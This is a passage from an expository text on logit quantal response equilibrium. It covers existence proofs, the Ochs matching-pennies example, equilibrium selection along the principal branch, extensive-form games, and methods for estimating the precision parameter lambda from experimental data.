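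Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that every game with finitely many players and actions has a QRE. By this theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The lists of choice probabilities form such a set. Expected payoffs change continuously with the other players' probabilities, and choice probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs, so the map from believed to chosen probabilities is continuous. The point it leaves unmoved is a QRE. In the location example, the graph of the response against p starts above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends below it at p = 1, so it must cross the diagonal in between.

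The argument fails if choice probabilities jump as payoffs change. In *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Zhang (2012) considers players who choose between two actions with equal probability when λ times the payoff difference is below 1, and otherwise always take the better action. In Zhang's example, Row pays Column 1 if both pick their first action, 2 if both pick their second, and nothing otherwise. Once λ reaches 2, Row always switches away from Column's action and Column always switches to match Row's, so no list of probabilities reproduces itself.

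### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

The lopsided matching-pennies game from earlier comes from an experiment that Jack Ochs published in 1995. One player, Row, chooses Up or Down, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. In 1982 US cents, Row earns 1.114 at (Up, Left) and 0.2785 at (Down, Right). Column earns 1.114 at the other two outcomes, and all other payoffs are zero.

Row plays Up with probability p, and Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 1.114q from Up and 0.2785(1 − q) from Down. Column's is 1.114(1 − p) from Left and 1.114p from Right. Converting the payoffs to cents does not change the only Nash equilibrium, which is p = 0.5 and q = 0.2.

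Putting the payoff differences into the two-action logit rule gives the conditions for a QRE:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(1.3925q − 0.2785))]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(1.114λ(2p − 1))]

In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so the two curves cross only once. For λ = 1.5, Turocy computes that they cross at p ≈ 0.608 and q ≈ 0.411.

We can check this by hand, starting with Row. If Column plays Left with probability 0.411, Up is worth 1.114 × 0.411 = 0.458 and Down is worth 0.2785 × 0.589 = 0.164. The difference is 0.294, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.441. The rule then gives Up a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.441)) = 0.608.

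For Column, Left is worth 1.114 × 0.392 = 0.437 and Right is worth 1.114 × 0.608 = 0.677. Multiplying the difference of −0.240 by 1.5 gives −0.361, so Column plays Left with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.361)) = 0.411. Each player's probability is the correct noisy response to the other's.

Column's noise makes Up better than Down for Row. A perfectly rational Row would play Up every time against this Column, but would be indifferent against a Column who played the Nash equilibrium. Adding random errors to Nash play would not capture this effect, because it would leave out how the players respond to each other's errors.

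Starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the two equations does not always lead to the solution. In this game, the guesses converge when λ is low, but above about λ = 2.5 they swing further and further from the QRE unless they start exactly on it. Turocy therefore warns against this method and recommends following the equilibrium as λ changes. For the same reason, the existence of a QRE does not explain how players would arrive at one.

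### The own-payoff effect

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with the probability that makes Column indifferent, so this probability depends only on Column's payoffs. Doubling Row's larger prize from 1.114 to 2.228 leaves the probability at 0.5. In the logit QRE at λ = 1.5, the same change raises it from 0.608 to 0.701. This is called the own-payoff effect. People in laboratory matching-pennies games also tend to favour the action with the larger prize.

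The following table shows how the equilibrium in the original game changes with λ.

| λ | P(Up) | P(Left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 |
| 1.5 | 0.608 | 0.411 |
| 2.4 | 0.619 | 0.346 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.558 | 0.217 |
| 50 | 0.512 | 0.201 |
| infinity | 0.500 | 0.200 |

At λ = 0, both players choose at random, so Row plays Up half the time, the same frequency as in the Nash equilibrium. Because Column plays Left half the time, Up is worth 0.557 to Row and Down only 0.139, so a small increase in λ moves Row toward Up. Column is initially indifferent between Left and Right, and starts to favour Right only because Row has started to favour Up.

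As Column plays Right more often, Up becomes less valuable to Row. Beyond about λ = 2.4, this loss outweighs the effect of Row's greater precision, and the probability of Up begins to fall. Between λ = 0 and about λ = 2.4, Row moves steadily further from Nash play while becoming more precise, so distance from the Nash equilibrium is a poor measure of a player's rationality.

Row's probability of Up, p, never returns to exactly 0.5 at any finite λ. In the Nash equilibrium, Column is indifferent but plays Right four times as often as Left. An indifferent logit player splits evenly, so Column favours Right only if it has the higher expected payoff, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. Column's odds of Right over Left are exp(1.114λ(2p − 1)). For these odds to be close to 4 when λ is large, p must be about 0.5 + 0.62/λ, which approaches 0.5 as λ grows.

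### When several equilibria exist

The Ochs game has one QRE at each λ, but other games can have more. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and each gains 1 if they choose the same side. Write m for the probability of left minus the probability of right. In a logit QRE, both drivers have the same m, and it satisfies

m = tanh(λm/2)

Choosing evenly, m = 0, is always a solution. The curve on the right has slope λ/2 there, so when λ is at most 2 it meets the straight line m only at that point. When λ is above 2, there are two more solutions. At λ = 3, both drivers choose left with the same probability, which can be 0.93, 0.5 or 0.07. Once players are precise enough, each driver's small preference for one side gives the other a larger preference for the same side, so the preference sustains itself.

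Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves a general condition for a unique logit equilibrium when payoffs are linear in the choice probabilities. The condition depends on the game's feedback, which is how strongly payoff differences react to a change in the probabilities. There is exactly one equilibrium if λ times the feedback is below 2, whereas the standard argument required it to be below 1. The feedback in the driving game is 1, so the threshold is λ = 2, which is where the extra equilibria appear. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the Ochs game it guarantees one equilibrium only up to about λ = 1.8.

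Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found that games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma, can have several logit QRE at intermediate precision. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 5 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0.9. In one QRE at λ = 4, both players cooperate about 9.5% of the time. In another, the first player cooperates 40% of the time and the second almost never does, and in a third the roles are reversed. A player facing a near-certain defector loses only 0.1 by cooperating, and so often does it by mistake. The other player then has a lot to gain from defecting, and so seldom cooperates.

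### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

As λ grows without bound, any convergent sequence of logit QRE converges to a Nash equilibrium. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that a sequence of QRE, with λ rising to infinity, converges to a limit that is not a Nash equilibrium. At that limit, some player gives positive probability to an action a even though another action b has a payoff higher by 2d, where d > 0.

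Expected payoffs change continuously with the players' probabilities. For all sufficiently large λ in the sequence, the advantage of b over a is therefore at least d. The logit rule gives

P(a)/P(b) = exp(−λ × advantage of b) ≤ exp(−λd)

Since P(b) is at most 1, P(a) is at most exp(−λd), which falls to zero as λ grows. This contradicts the assumption that a has positive probability at the limit, so the limit must be a Nash equilibrium.

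The theorem also implies that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. A QRE exists at every λ, so we can take a sequence of QREs with λ growing without bound. Some subsequence converges, and by the theorem its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

At finite λ, the bound from the single-agent case applies to each player, so a player with n actions could gain at most 0.37(n − 1)/λ by switching to a best response to the others. In the Ochs game at λ = 1.5, this bound is 0.245 cents per round. Row could gain 0.115 cents, because Row plays Down 39% of the time when Up is worth 0.294 cents more.

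The proof works because errors that lower a player's payoff disappear as λ grows. Zhang points out that a rule can satisfy the usual requirements for a quantal response function without making these errors disappear. Suppose players follow the logit rule half the time and choose uniformly the other half. In the Ochs game, Column would then play Left at least a quarter of the time, more than the Nash probability of 0.2. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of Up converges to 0.75 and that of Left to 0.25. The fixed probability of choosing at random keeps the players from reaching the Nash equilibrium, however precise they are the rest of the time.

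The converse of the theorem is false, because some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of logit QRE. In a game that Zhang studies, the first player decides whether to give up 1 unit of payoff to help the second. The second decides whether to punish a refusal, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the refuser's by 5. If the first player expects punishment with a probability of at least 0.2, helping is a best response. The second player then never has to punish, so the probability of punishing doesn't affect their payoff. Every punishment probability from 0.2 to 1 therefore belongs to a Nash equilibrium in which the first player helps.

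Only two of these equilibria are limits of logit QRE. If the punishment probability stays above 0.2, refusals become exponentially rare as λ grows. The payoff the second player expects to lose by planning to punish then vanishes even when multiplied by λ, so the punishment probability approaches 0.5. In the other limit, the punishment probability approaches 0.2, the first player is nearly indifferent, and refusals disappear more slowly. Logit QRE also has a third limit, in which the first player refuses and the second does not punish.

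### The path that starts at random play

Since there can be several limits, a theory of noisy play needs a way to choose one. McKelvey and Palfrey start at λ = 0, where uniform play is the only QRE, and follow the path of equilibria from there as λ changes. This path, called the principal branch, leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium in generic games, meaning all but exceptional combinations of payoffs.

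At a given λ, a QRE is defined by as many independent equations as unknown probabilities. Letting λ vary adds one unknown, so in generic games the solutions form smooth curves that do not cross. The curve that starts at uniform play cannot return to λ = 0, because uniform play is the only solution there. It also cannot end midway or go on forever within a limited range of λ. It must therefore continue to infinite λ, where its endpoint is a Nash equilibrium by the limit theorem. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends the result from the logit rule to a wider class of smooth rules.

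The driving game is an exception. Its path splits into three at λ = 2 because the payoffs are the same for left and right. A slight advantage for one side would remove the split.

One interpretation of the path is that players start out confused and gain precision with experience. But the path can double back, with λ falling for a stretch before it rises again. Players whose precision only rises could not follow such a stretch, so their behaviour would have to jump to another part of the curve. The path is still useful for calculation. Gambit, a software package for game theory, follows it numerically and stops once no player could gain more than a small fraction of the payoff range by deviating.

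In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, and hare always pays 3. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria, and so is each choosing stag with probability 3/4. In any logit QRE, the two hunters have the same probability p of choosing stag, because the one with the lower probability would otherwise have the more encouraging partner. The condition is

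p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))]

At λ = 0, the probability p of choosing stag is 1/2, so stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare has 3. A little precision therefore lowers p. The path can never return to 1/2, because hare is better at that point and a player with any precision would choose it more than half the time. The only Nash equilibrium with p below 1/2 is the one where both players choose hare, so the path must end there. The value of p is 0.28 at λ = 0.5, 0.06 at λ = 1 and 0.0025 at λ = 2.

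Each hunter earns 3 at the end of the path but would earn 4 at the stag equilibrium. Some QRE converge to stag, but they first appear at about λ = 3.6, with p near 0.93, and no path connects them to random play. Stag is too risky with a partner who chooses at random, and as both hunters become more precise, each has more reason to avoid it. If hare paid less than 2, stag would be the better action against a random partner and the path would end at stag.

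Behaviour along the path can differ greatly from behaviour at its end. In the punishment game, the path leads to helping when the fine is 5 and to refusal when it is 4. Yet with a fine of 4, the first player still helps 70% of the time at λ = 1.75 and about 41% of the time at λ = 2.25. An experiment with moderately precise players could therefore show widespread helping even though the selected Nash equilibrium has none.

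The path also depends on actions that no sensible player would take. In the next table, each entry is a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays first | Other plays second | Other plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 6 |

With only the first two actions, the path ends with both players choosing the first. Adding the third action, which always pays less than the second, makes the path end with both choosing the second. When both players choose uniformly at random, the third action now has a probability of 1/3, which raises the average payoff of the second action to 4, compared with 2.33 for the first. Zhang proves that, in two-player games with identical roles, adding one suitable dominated action can lead the path to any equilibrium in which both players choose the same action and would strictly lose by deviating. This resembles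 the red and blue bus problem, where the prediction depended on how the modeller listed the options.

### Where the path departs from risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria. In a two-player game with two actions per player and two equilibria from which either player would strictly lose by deviating alone, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1 by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 9, so hare is risk-dominant, in agreement with the path.

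Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) claimed that this agreement was general. Zhang found a mistake in the proof, which used a stronger condition than risk dominance. The proof required both players to do better with their actions from the same equilibrium when the opponent chooses each action with equal probability. The path leads to that equilibrium when this condition holds, but Zhang and Hofbauer's *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016) reports that it may otherwise end at the other equilibrium.

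Suppose Row and Column each choose A or B and earn nothing unless they match. Matching on A pays Row 9 and Column 1, while matching on B pays Row 4 and Column 3. The product of the two players' payoffs is 9 for A and 12 for B, so B is risk-dominant. Against an opponent who chooses each option half the time, Row gains 2.5 by choosing A rather than B, while Column gains only 1 by choosing B rather than A. Since both players have the same λ, Row moves toward A faster than Column moves toward B as λ rises. At λ = 0.44, Row chooses A three-quarters of the time, which makes Column indifferent. Beyond that point, A is better for both players, and the path ends with both choosing A.

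Multiplying Column's payoffs by 4 leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, and B is still risk-dominant, with products of 36 and 48. But Column now responds four times as strongly at any given λ, and the path now ends at B. The selected equilibrium therefore depends on the relative size of the two players' payoffs, whereas risk dominance does not. This dependence may be reasonable when payoffs are money and the players are similar, but it is hard to justify when payoffs are utilities on arbitrary scales.

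Zhang and Hofbauer give a simple rule for a related model, Harsanyi's logarithmic game, in which each player maximises λ times expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of that player's choice probabilities. When each player has two actions, the path leads to the equilibrium where the square roots of the two players' deviation losses have the larger sum. For the original payoffs, the sums are √9 + √1 = 4 for A and √4 + √3 ≈ 3.73 for B. After multiplying Column's payoffs by 4, they are 5 and 5.46. The rule therefore selects A in the original game and B in the rescaled one, as the logit path does. In Zhang's numerical comparison of six noise models, including the logit rule, the choice of model had little effect on which equilibrium the path reached.

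The rule does not extend far beyond this case. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study games in which players receive nothing unless they all choose the same action. They prove that the square-root rule holds for two players with any number of actions in the logarithmic game, but they give a counterexample with three players. The players' payoffs are 16, 1 and 1 if they all choose action A, and 4.41 each if they all choose action B. The square roots sum to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, yet the path leads to A. Dong and Zhang give a more complicated index that works for any number of players, but they have no comparable rule for the logit model.

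In Dong and Zhang's games, the path always leads to an outcome that is better for every player than any other coordinated outcome. This result does not apply to the stag hunt, where a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 even if the other chooses stag. The noisy hunters end up at the worse equilibrium because they can get something without coordinating.

### Games with several moves

A game that unfolds over time can be analysed in its normal form, which lists every complete plan a player could follow and treats the choice of plan as a single move. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games via a Sequence-Form Variant* (Hou, 2026) instead uses sequences of actions, whose number grows only linearly. The limit of full rationality is a Nash equilibrium, but such an equilibrium can depend on a threat that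 no one would carry out.

Suppose a firm can stay out of a market and earn 9, or enter it. If it enters, the established firm can either share the market, so that the entrant earns 10 and the established firm earns 5, or start a price war, so that both earn 0. After entry, the established firm earns more by sharing, so the entrant should enter. But there are also Nash equilibria in which the entrant stays out because the established firm plans to start a price war with a probability of at least 0.1. This plan doesn't reduce the established firm's profit as long as no one enters.

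In the logit QRE of the normal form, the two firms choose their plans at the same time. If the probability of entry is e, planning to share is worth only 5e more than planning a price war. When λ is small, the established firm chooses almost evenly between the two plans, so the entrant tends to stay out. This lowers e, which gives the established firm even less reason to plan to share. At λ = 1, the entrant enters just 2.4% of the time. In the limit, it never enters, and the established firm plans a price war with probability one half.

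*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) defines the agent QRE, which treats each player as a set of separate agents, one for each of the player's decision points. Each agent responds noisily to the payoffs expected from that point on, given how everyone will play later.

The established firm's agent chooses only after entry has happened, so its payoff from sharing is now 5 higher than from a price war, however unlikely entry is. It shares with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5λ)). The entrant prefers to enter once this probability exceeds 0.9, which happens at λ = 0.44. At λ = 1, the established firm shares 99.3% of the time and the entrant enters 72% of the time. As λ goes to infinity, both probabilities approach 1.

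This limit is a sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium for games with several moves. It specifies what players do at each decision point and what they believe there about earlier moves they could not observe. Every choice must be best given those beliefs, even at points that play never reaches. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small positive probability.

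Agent QRE meets these requirements in the limit because, at finite λ, every action has positive probability. Play can therefore reach every decision point that chance allows, and Bayes' rule determines what players should believe there. If an action is worse than another by a fixed amount in the limit, its probability falls exponentially, as in the earlier proof. Turocy's *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) states the general result that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent QRE is a sequential equilibrium. Turocy computes these sequences with logarithms of probabilities, which remain manageable when the probabilities become tiny. At λ = 200, the established firm's probability of a price war is about exp(−1000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

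A game can have several sequential equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey found that in generic games, following the path from random play in the logit version of agent QRE again leads to exactly one of them.

Agent QRE's predictions also depend on how a choice is divided into steps. If a player picks among three equally good actions in one step, each has a probability of 1/3. If the player first decides whether to take the first action and then, if not, picks between the other two, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In standard theory, the two versions are the same game, but McKelvey and Palfrey report that their model's predictions match some experiments in which people played such versions differently.

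The difference arises because the agent at the first step values the second step by its mean payoff. Under Pitis's formula for the value of a state, having two equally good actions available would add (log 2)/λ to that value. The odds of continuing to the second step would then be 2 to 1, and each of the three actions would again have probability 1/3.

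## Estimating precision from observed choices

No theory determines the value of λ, so researchers estimate it from data. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. For one person facing known payoffs, this is the λ at which the average payoff predicted by the model equals the average payoff of the options the person chose.

### One decision-maker

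Take the earlier example with expected payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose someone makes 100 independent choices and takes the coin flip 60 times, takes the sure payment 30 times and walks away 10 times. Under the logit rule, the probability of any particular sequence with these counts is P(1)⁶⁰ × P(2)³⁰ × P(3)¹⁰. It is easier to work with the logarithm. With cᵢ choices of action i and N choices in total,

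log-likelihood = λ(c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ) − N log[exp(λu₁) + … + exp(λuₙ)]

The derivative of the last logarithm with respect to λ is ū, the mean payoff under the rule. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

(c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ) − Nū

which is zero when the model's mean payoff equals the average expected payoff of the actions the person chose. Here that average is (60 × 3 + 30 × 2)/100 = 2.4. The mean payoff under the rule is 2.303 at λ = 0.5 and 2.635 at λ = 1, and it reaches 2.4 at about λ = 0.61. The mean payoff rises steadily with λ, so no other value can match. The fitted probabilities are 0.588, 0.319 and 0.094, close to the observed frequencies.

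Someone who took the coin flip 80 times and walked away 20 times would also average 2.4, so they would get the same λ and the same log-likelihood, about −89.9. But the highest log-likelihood that any fixed set of probabilities could reach is −89.8 for the first person and −50.0 for the second. The logit rule therefore fits the first person's choices almost perfectly and the second person's badly, a difference that can't be seen from the estimate of λ alone.

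The slope falls at a rate of N times the variance of the payoff under the rule, so the standard error is approximately 1/√(N × variance). For the first person this is 0.11. If λ were 5, the standard error after 100 choices would be about 1.2, because a very precise agent seldom makes the mistakes that distinguish one high λ from another. An agent with λ = 2 has a 27% chance of taking the coin flip in all ten of ten choices, which would make the estimate infinite. Anyone whose average payoff is below 1.667, the mean from random choice, gets an estimate of 0 if negative values are ruled out.

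### Two methods for games

In a QRE, changing λ also changes each player's expected payoffs, because it changes how the others behave. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore searched over the logit QRE, including the Nash equilibria that these approach as λ goes to infinity. Each equilibrium gives every action a probability, which determines the likelihood of the observed choices. Their estimate is the λ of the equilibrium with the highest likelihood.

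McKelvey and Palfrey checked a grid of λ values. Gambit instead follows the path of equilibria that starts at random play. It takes a small step along the path's current direction, corrects the result back to an equilibrium, and looks for the point where the likelihood peaks. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show that the likelihood can have more than one peak for some choice frequencies in the Ochs game, so the search should not stop at the first. In games with several equilibria, the best fit might also lie on a curve separate from this path.

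In 2005, Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut for estimating λ in auctions with too many possible bids to solve for the equilibrium. If the players are in a QRE, their beliefs about each other are correct, so the observed frequencies of their actions estimate both their behaviour and their beliefs. The researcher uses those frequencies to calculate the expected payoff of each action, treats the payoffs as fixed, and fits λ as if each player were deciding alone.

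In the first 16 rounds of the Ochs game, Row played Up 52.7% of the time and Column played Left 36.6%. Given those frequencies, the expected payoff to Row was 0.408 cents from Up and 0.177 from Down, and the expected payoff to Column was 0.527 cents from Left and 0.587 from Right. The single λ that best fits both players' choices is about 1.01.

As in the one-person case, this λ makes the model's expected payoff equal the observed payoff, but here both are totals across all players. Bland and Turocy prove this and add that the fitted probabilities are the most random, as measured by entropy, of any that earn at least that total. At λ = 1.01, the fitted probabilities are 55.7% for Up and 48.5% for Left. Row earned less than the model expects for Row, and Column earned more than it expects for Column by the same amount.

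The two methods give the same λ if the observed frequencies are exactly those of a QRE. Otherwise they can differ, because the payoff method ignores how a change in λ would alter the other players' behaviour. The payoff method is faster, because following the path requires calculating expected payoffs at every step. With four players and ten actions each, every step involves 10,000 combinations of actions. In 2016, Turocy put the practical limit at about 100 strategies in total. By 2024, Bland and Turocy could trace the path for an auction with two bidders, 50 possible valuations and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes. They conclude that a two-player game is rarely, if ever, too large for the path method.

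In *Application*, Bland also warns that the payoff method can give unreliable results, although Bland (2019) used it. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a third method, which approximates the equilibrium by simulation and can estimate λ when a game has several equilibria.

### Infinity and zero from the same choices

Turocy used Gambit to repeat McKelvey and Palfrey's analysis of the Ochs data and obtained the same values of λ, then applied the payoff method to the same frequencies. The values are per 1982 cent.

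| Rounds | Observed P(Up) | Observed P(Left) | λ, path method | λ, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinity | 0 |

For the last four rounds, the path method estimates Nash play, while the payoff method estimates completely random play. Row played Up less than half the time in these rounds, which no logit QRE of this game allows. The logit QRE with the highest likelihood is the end of the path, where Up has probability 0.5 and Left has probability 0.2.

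The payoff method compares each player's choices with the action that would have paid most against the other player's actual choices. Up was worth 0.317 cents to Row and Down was worth 0.199, yet Row chose Down more often. Left was worth 0.607 cents to Column and Right was worth 0.507, yet Column chose Right 71.5% of the time. Because both players favoured the worse action, any λ above zero makes their choices less probable than random choice (λ = 0) does. Together they earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

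This can happen even if the players follow the Nash equilibrium exactly. At that equilibrium both players are indifferent between their actions, so a small chance variation in one player's choices determines which action is better for the other. In this game, the players' total payoff is below that of random play whenever Row plays Up less than half the time, and the payoff method then returns 0. About half of large samples of true Nash play would therefore appear completely random.

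The path method gives a more sensible answer for these rounds, but an infinite λ means only that no finite value fits better, not that the players made no mistakes. With the number of plays that Turocy entered, a λ of 50 lowers the log-likelihood by only about 1.1, which is within the drop of 1.9 that a 95% confidence interval usually allows.

The path method also fits the first block poorly. It predicts that Row plays Up 61.5% of the time, nearly nine percentage points above the observed frequency, because no point on the path is close to both players' behaviour.

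The remaining discrepancy in the replication is the log-likelihood for the first block, which Turocy calculated as −2,796 and McKelvey and Palfrey reported as −1,747. The log-likelihoods would agree if the block contained 1,280 plays for each role instead of the 2,048 that Turocy entered. The number of plays affects how certain we can be about the best λ, but not its value.

### How far one estimate can be from the truth

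Turocy tested how the methods perform when the model is correct by simulating 100 experiments of the Ochs game, each with 50 plays and a true λ of 1.5.

| | Path method | Payoff method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.05 to 1.88 | 0.87 to 1.64 |
| Lowest and highest | 0 and 5.17 | 0 and 5.44 |

The path method is right on average, while the payoff method gives values about 10% too low. But a typical single estimate is off by much more than that. In one simulated experiment, Row played Up 25 times out of 50, and both methods returned 0. In another, Column played Left only 13 times instead of the expected 20 or 21, and both returned more than 5. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that the players chose at random or that they were three times as precise as they were.

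We can therefore learn little from a small experiment's published λ without a confidence interval. Larger samples help because the estimate's standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of plays. With 1,280 plays it would be about 0.15, if we treat repeated choices by the same person as independent. At that level of precision, the fall from 1.85 to 1.57 between the first two blocks of the Ochs data could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 3.31 is too large to explain that way.

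The payoff method's bias matters more when researchers compare treatments. Bland and Turocy simulated two versions of an auction that differed only in how much the bidders valued the prize. The true λ was 16 in both. The median estimate from the payoff method was 12.9 with low values and 15.0 with high values, compared with 16.1 and 16.2 from the path method. Someone using the payoff method could wrongly conclude that lower values had made the bidders less precise. Bland and Turocy also constructed games in which the payoff method overstates λ.

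Many researchers fit a QRE to measure something other than λ, such as risk aversion, and treat λ as a nuisance parameter. Turocy simulated a game with a true risk-aversion coefficient of 0.44. The average estimates were almost the same with the path method (0.550) and the payoff method (0.554), but both were well above the true value. In the auction, Bland and Turocy added a bonus of 1 for the pleasure of winning. With low values and λ = 16, the median estimate of this bonus was 1.00 with the path method and 0.96 with the payoff method, so the error in λ affected the bonus estimate only slightly.

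### When people differ in precision

All these estimates assume that everyone has the same λ. Suppose instead that half of a population has λ = 1 and half has λ = 3, and that each person follows the logit rule exactly. The table shows how often the population as a whole picks the better of two actions, and which single λ would produce the same frequency.

| Payoff gap | Share choosing the better action | Single λ that matches |
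|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.842 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 1.14 |

No single λ fits every row, so a population of logit choosers with different λ values does not choose as a single logit chooser would. When the gap is small, the λ that matches the population's choices is close to the average of 2. When the gap is 3, people with λ = 1 still make a mistake 4.7% of the time and people with λ = 3 almost never do, so nearly all the mistakes come from the less precise half.

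*Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves that with two actions, the single fitted λ is always below the population average unless everyone has the same λ. It approaches the average as the payoff gap shrinks to zero, and the lowest λ in the population as the gap grows. There is no such proof for more than two actions, but in about 8,000 simulated games with a variety of payoffs, the fitted λ was below the average 93% of the time. Across all the games, it was 85% of the average.

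Golman also shows how badly a single λ can transfer from one game to another. In an experiment by Guyer and Rapoport, one action always paid 1 more than the other, and people chose it 90% of the time. If everyone is the same, λ is log 9, or about 2.2. But the data fit equally well if half the people have a λ of 1.39 and the other half have a λ of 461 and almost never make a mistake. If all the payoffs are divided by 100, the better action's share falls to 50.5% with identical people, but only to 74.7% with the mixed population, because the precise half still notices a gap of 0.01. Fitting a single λ to the mixed population's choices at these lower payoffs would give about 108.

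The mixed population is an extreme case, but it shows how differences between people could produce the earlier finding that play responded less to the size of the payoffs than the logit model predicts. The λ that fits a mixed population falls as the stakes rise. Consistent with this, the model in that study fit better when it allowed players to differ.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, build differences in λ between players into the equilibrium. In a heterogeneous QRE, each player draws a λ from a distribution. Players know their own λ and the distribution, but not what the others drew. Each player follows the logit rule with their own λ, and the other players expect choice frequencies equal to the average of these choice probabilities over the distribution.

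Data from a single game may reveal almost nothing about this variation in λ across players. If half the players in each role of the Ochs game have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 2.5, the heterogeneous QRE has probabilities of 0.607 for Up and 0.413 for Left, compared with 0.608 and 0.411 in an ordinary QRE with λ = 1.5. It would take hundreds of thousands of plays to tell the two apart.

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 games, and fitted a version of the model in which λ is uniformly distributed across players. They could not reject the hypothesis that everyone had the same λ when they fitted each game separately, but they rejected it easily when they fitted all the games together. The single λ was 0.10 for each cent of payoff, while the heterogeneous version had values from 0 to 0.24, with a mean of 0.12. The single value is lower than the mean, as Golman's result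 would suggest.

But the improvement in fit was small. The log-likelihood rose by about 9 over 1,210 choices, so the typical probability the model gave to an observed choice rose by less than 1%. Giving each game its own λ, the same for everyone, raised the log-likelihood by 58 but required 16 more parameters. In these data, therefore, ignoring differences between games worsened the fit more than ignoring differences between people did. The heterogeneous model corrects the bias from averaging over people, but it does not produce a λ that fits every game.

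### Making values comparable

To compare values of λ across studies, we have to express them in the same units. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) combines ten experiments by converting their payoffs into expected cents. In one of them, each point gave a 1% chance of winning $2.50, so a point was worth 2.5 cents on average. In another, a point was worth 40 cents, but the experimenters paid for only one of 18 games, chosen at random, so a point was worth about 2.2 cents on average.

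Another way is to divide every payoff by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, so that they span a range of 1. λ must then be multiplied by that difference to leave the predictions unchanged.

The next table does this for the values that Turocy reports from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper.

| Experiment | λ per 1982 cent | Payoff range in 1982 cents | Rescaled λ |
|---|---|---|---|
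| Ochs, rounds 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| Ochs, rounds 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Ochs, rounds 33–48 | 3.31 | 1.11 | 3.7 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 9.13 | 11.9 |

The highest of these values is about seven times the lowest, and the λ for the last four rounds of the Ochs data is infinite. The values vary just as much across the games that Rogers and colleagues used. One game has payoffs from 11 to 91 cents. On the rescaled measure, the λ of 0.10 that they fitted to all 17 games becomes 8 for this game, but the λ of about 1 that best fits this game alone becomes about 80.

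If two actions differ by a tenth of the payoff range, the probability of choosing the better one is 54% at a rescaled λ of 1.7 and 77% at 11.9. A simulation that has to assume a value of λ should therefore test a wide range.

Rescaling by the payoff range also lets a single extreme outcome change the result, even if that outcome almost never happens. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead multiplies λ by the average range of the expected payoffs that players face when they decide. In the first block of the Ochs data, the better action was worth 0.231 cents more to Row and 0.060 cents more to Column, an average of 0.146. Multiplying by this average turns the λ of 1.85 into 0.27, compared with 2.1 when rescaling by the payoff range. A value of 0.27 means that an agent facing a typical decision with two actions would pick the better one only 57% of the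 time.

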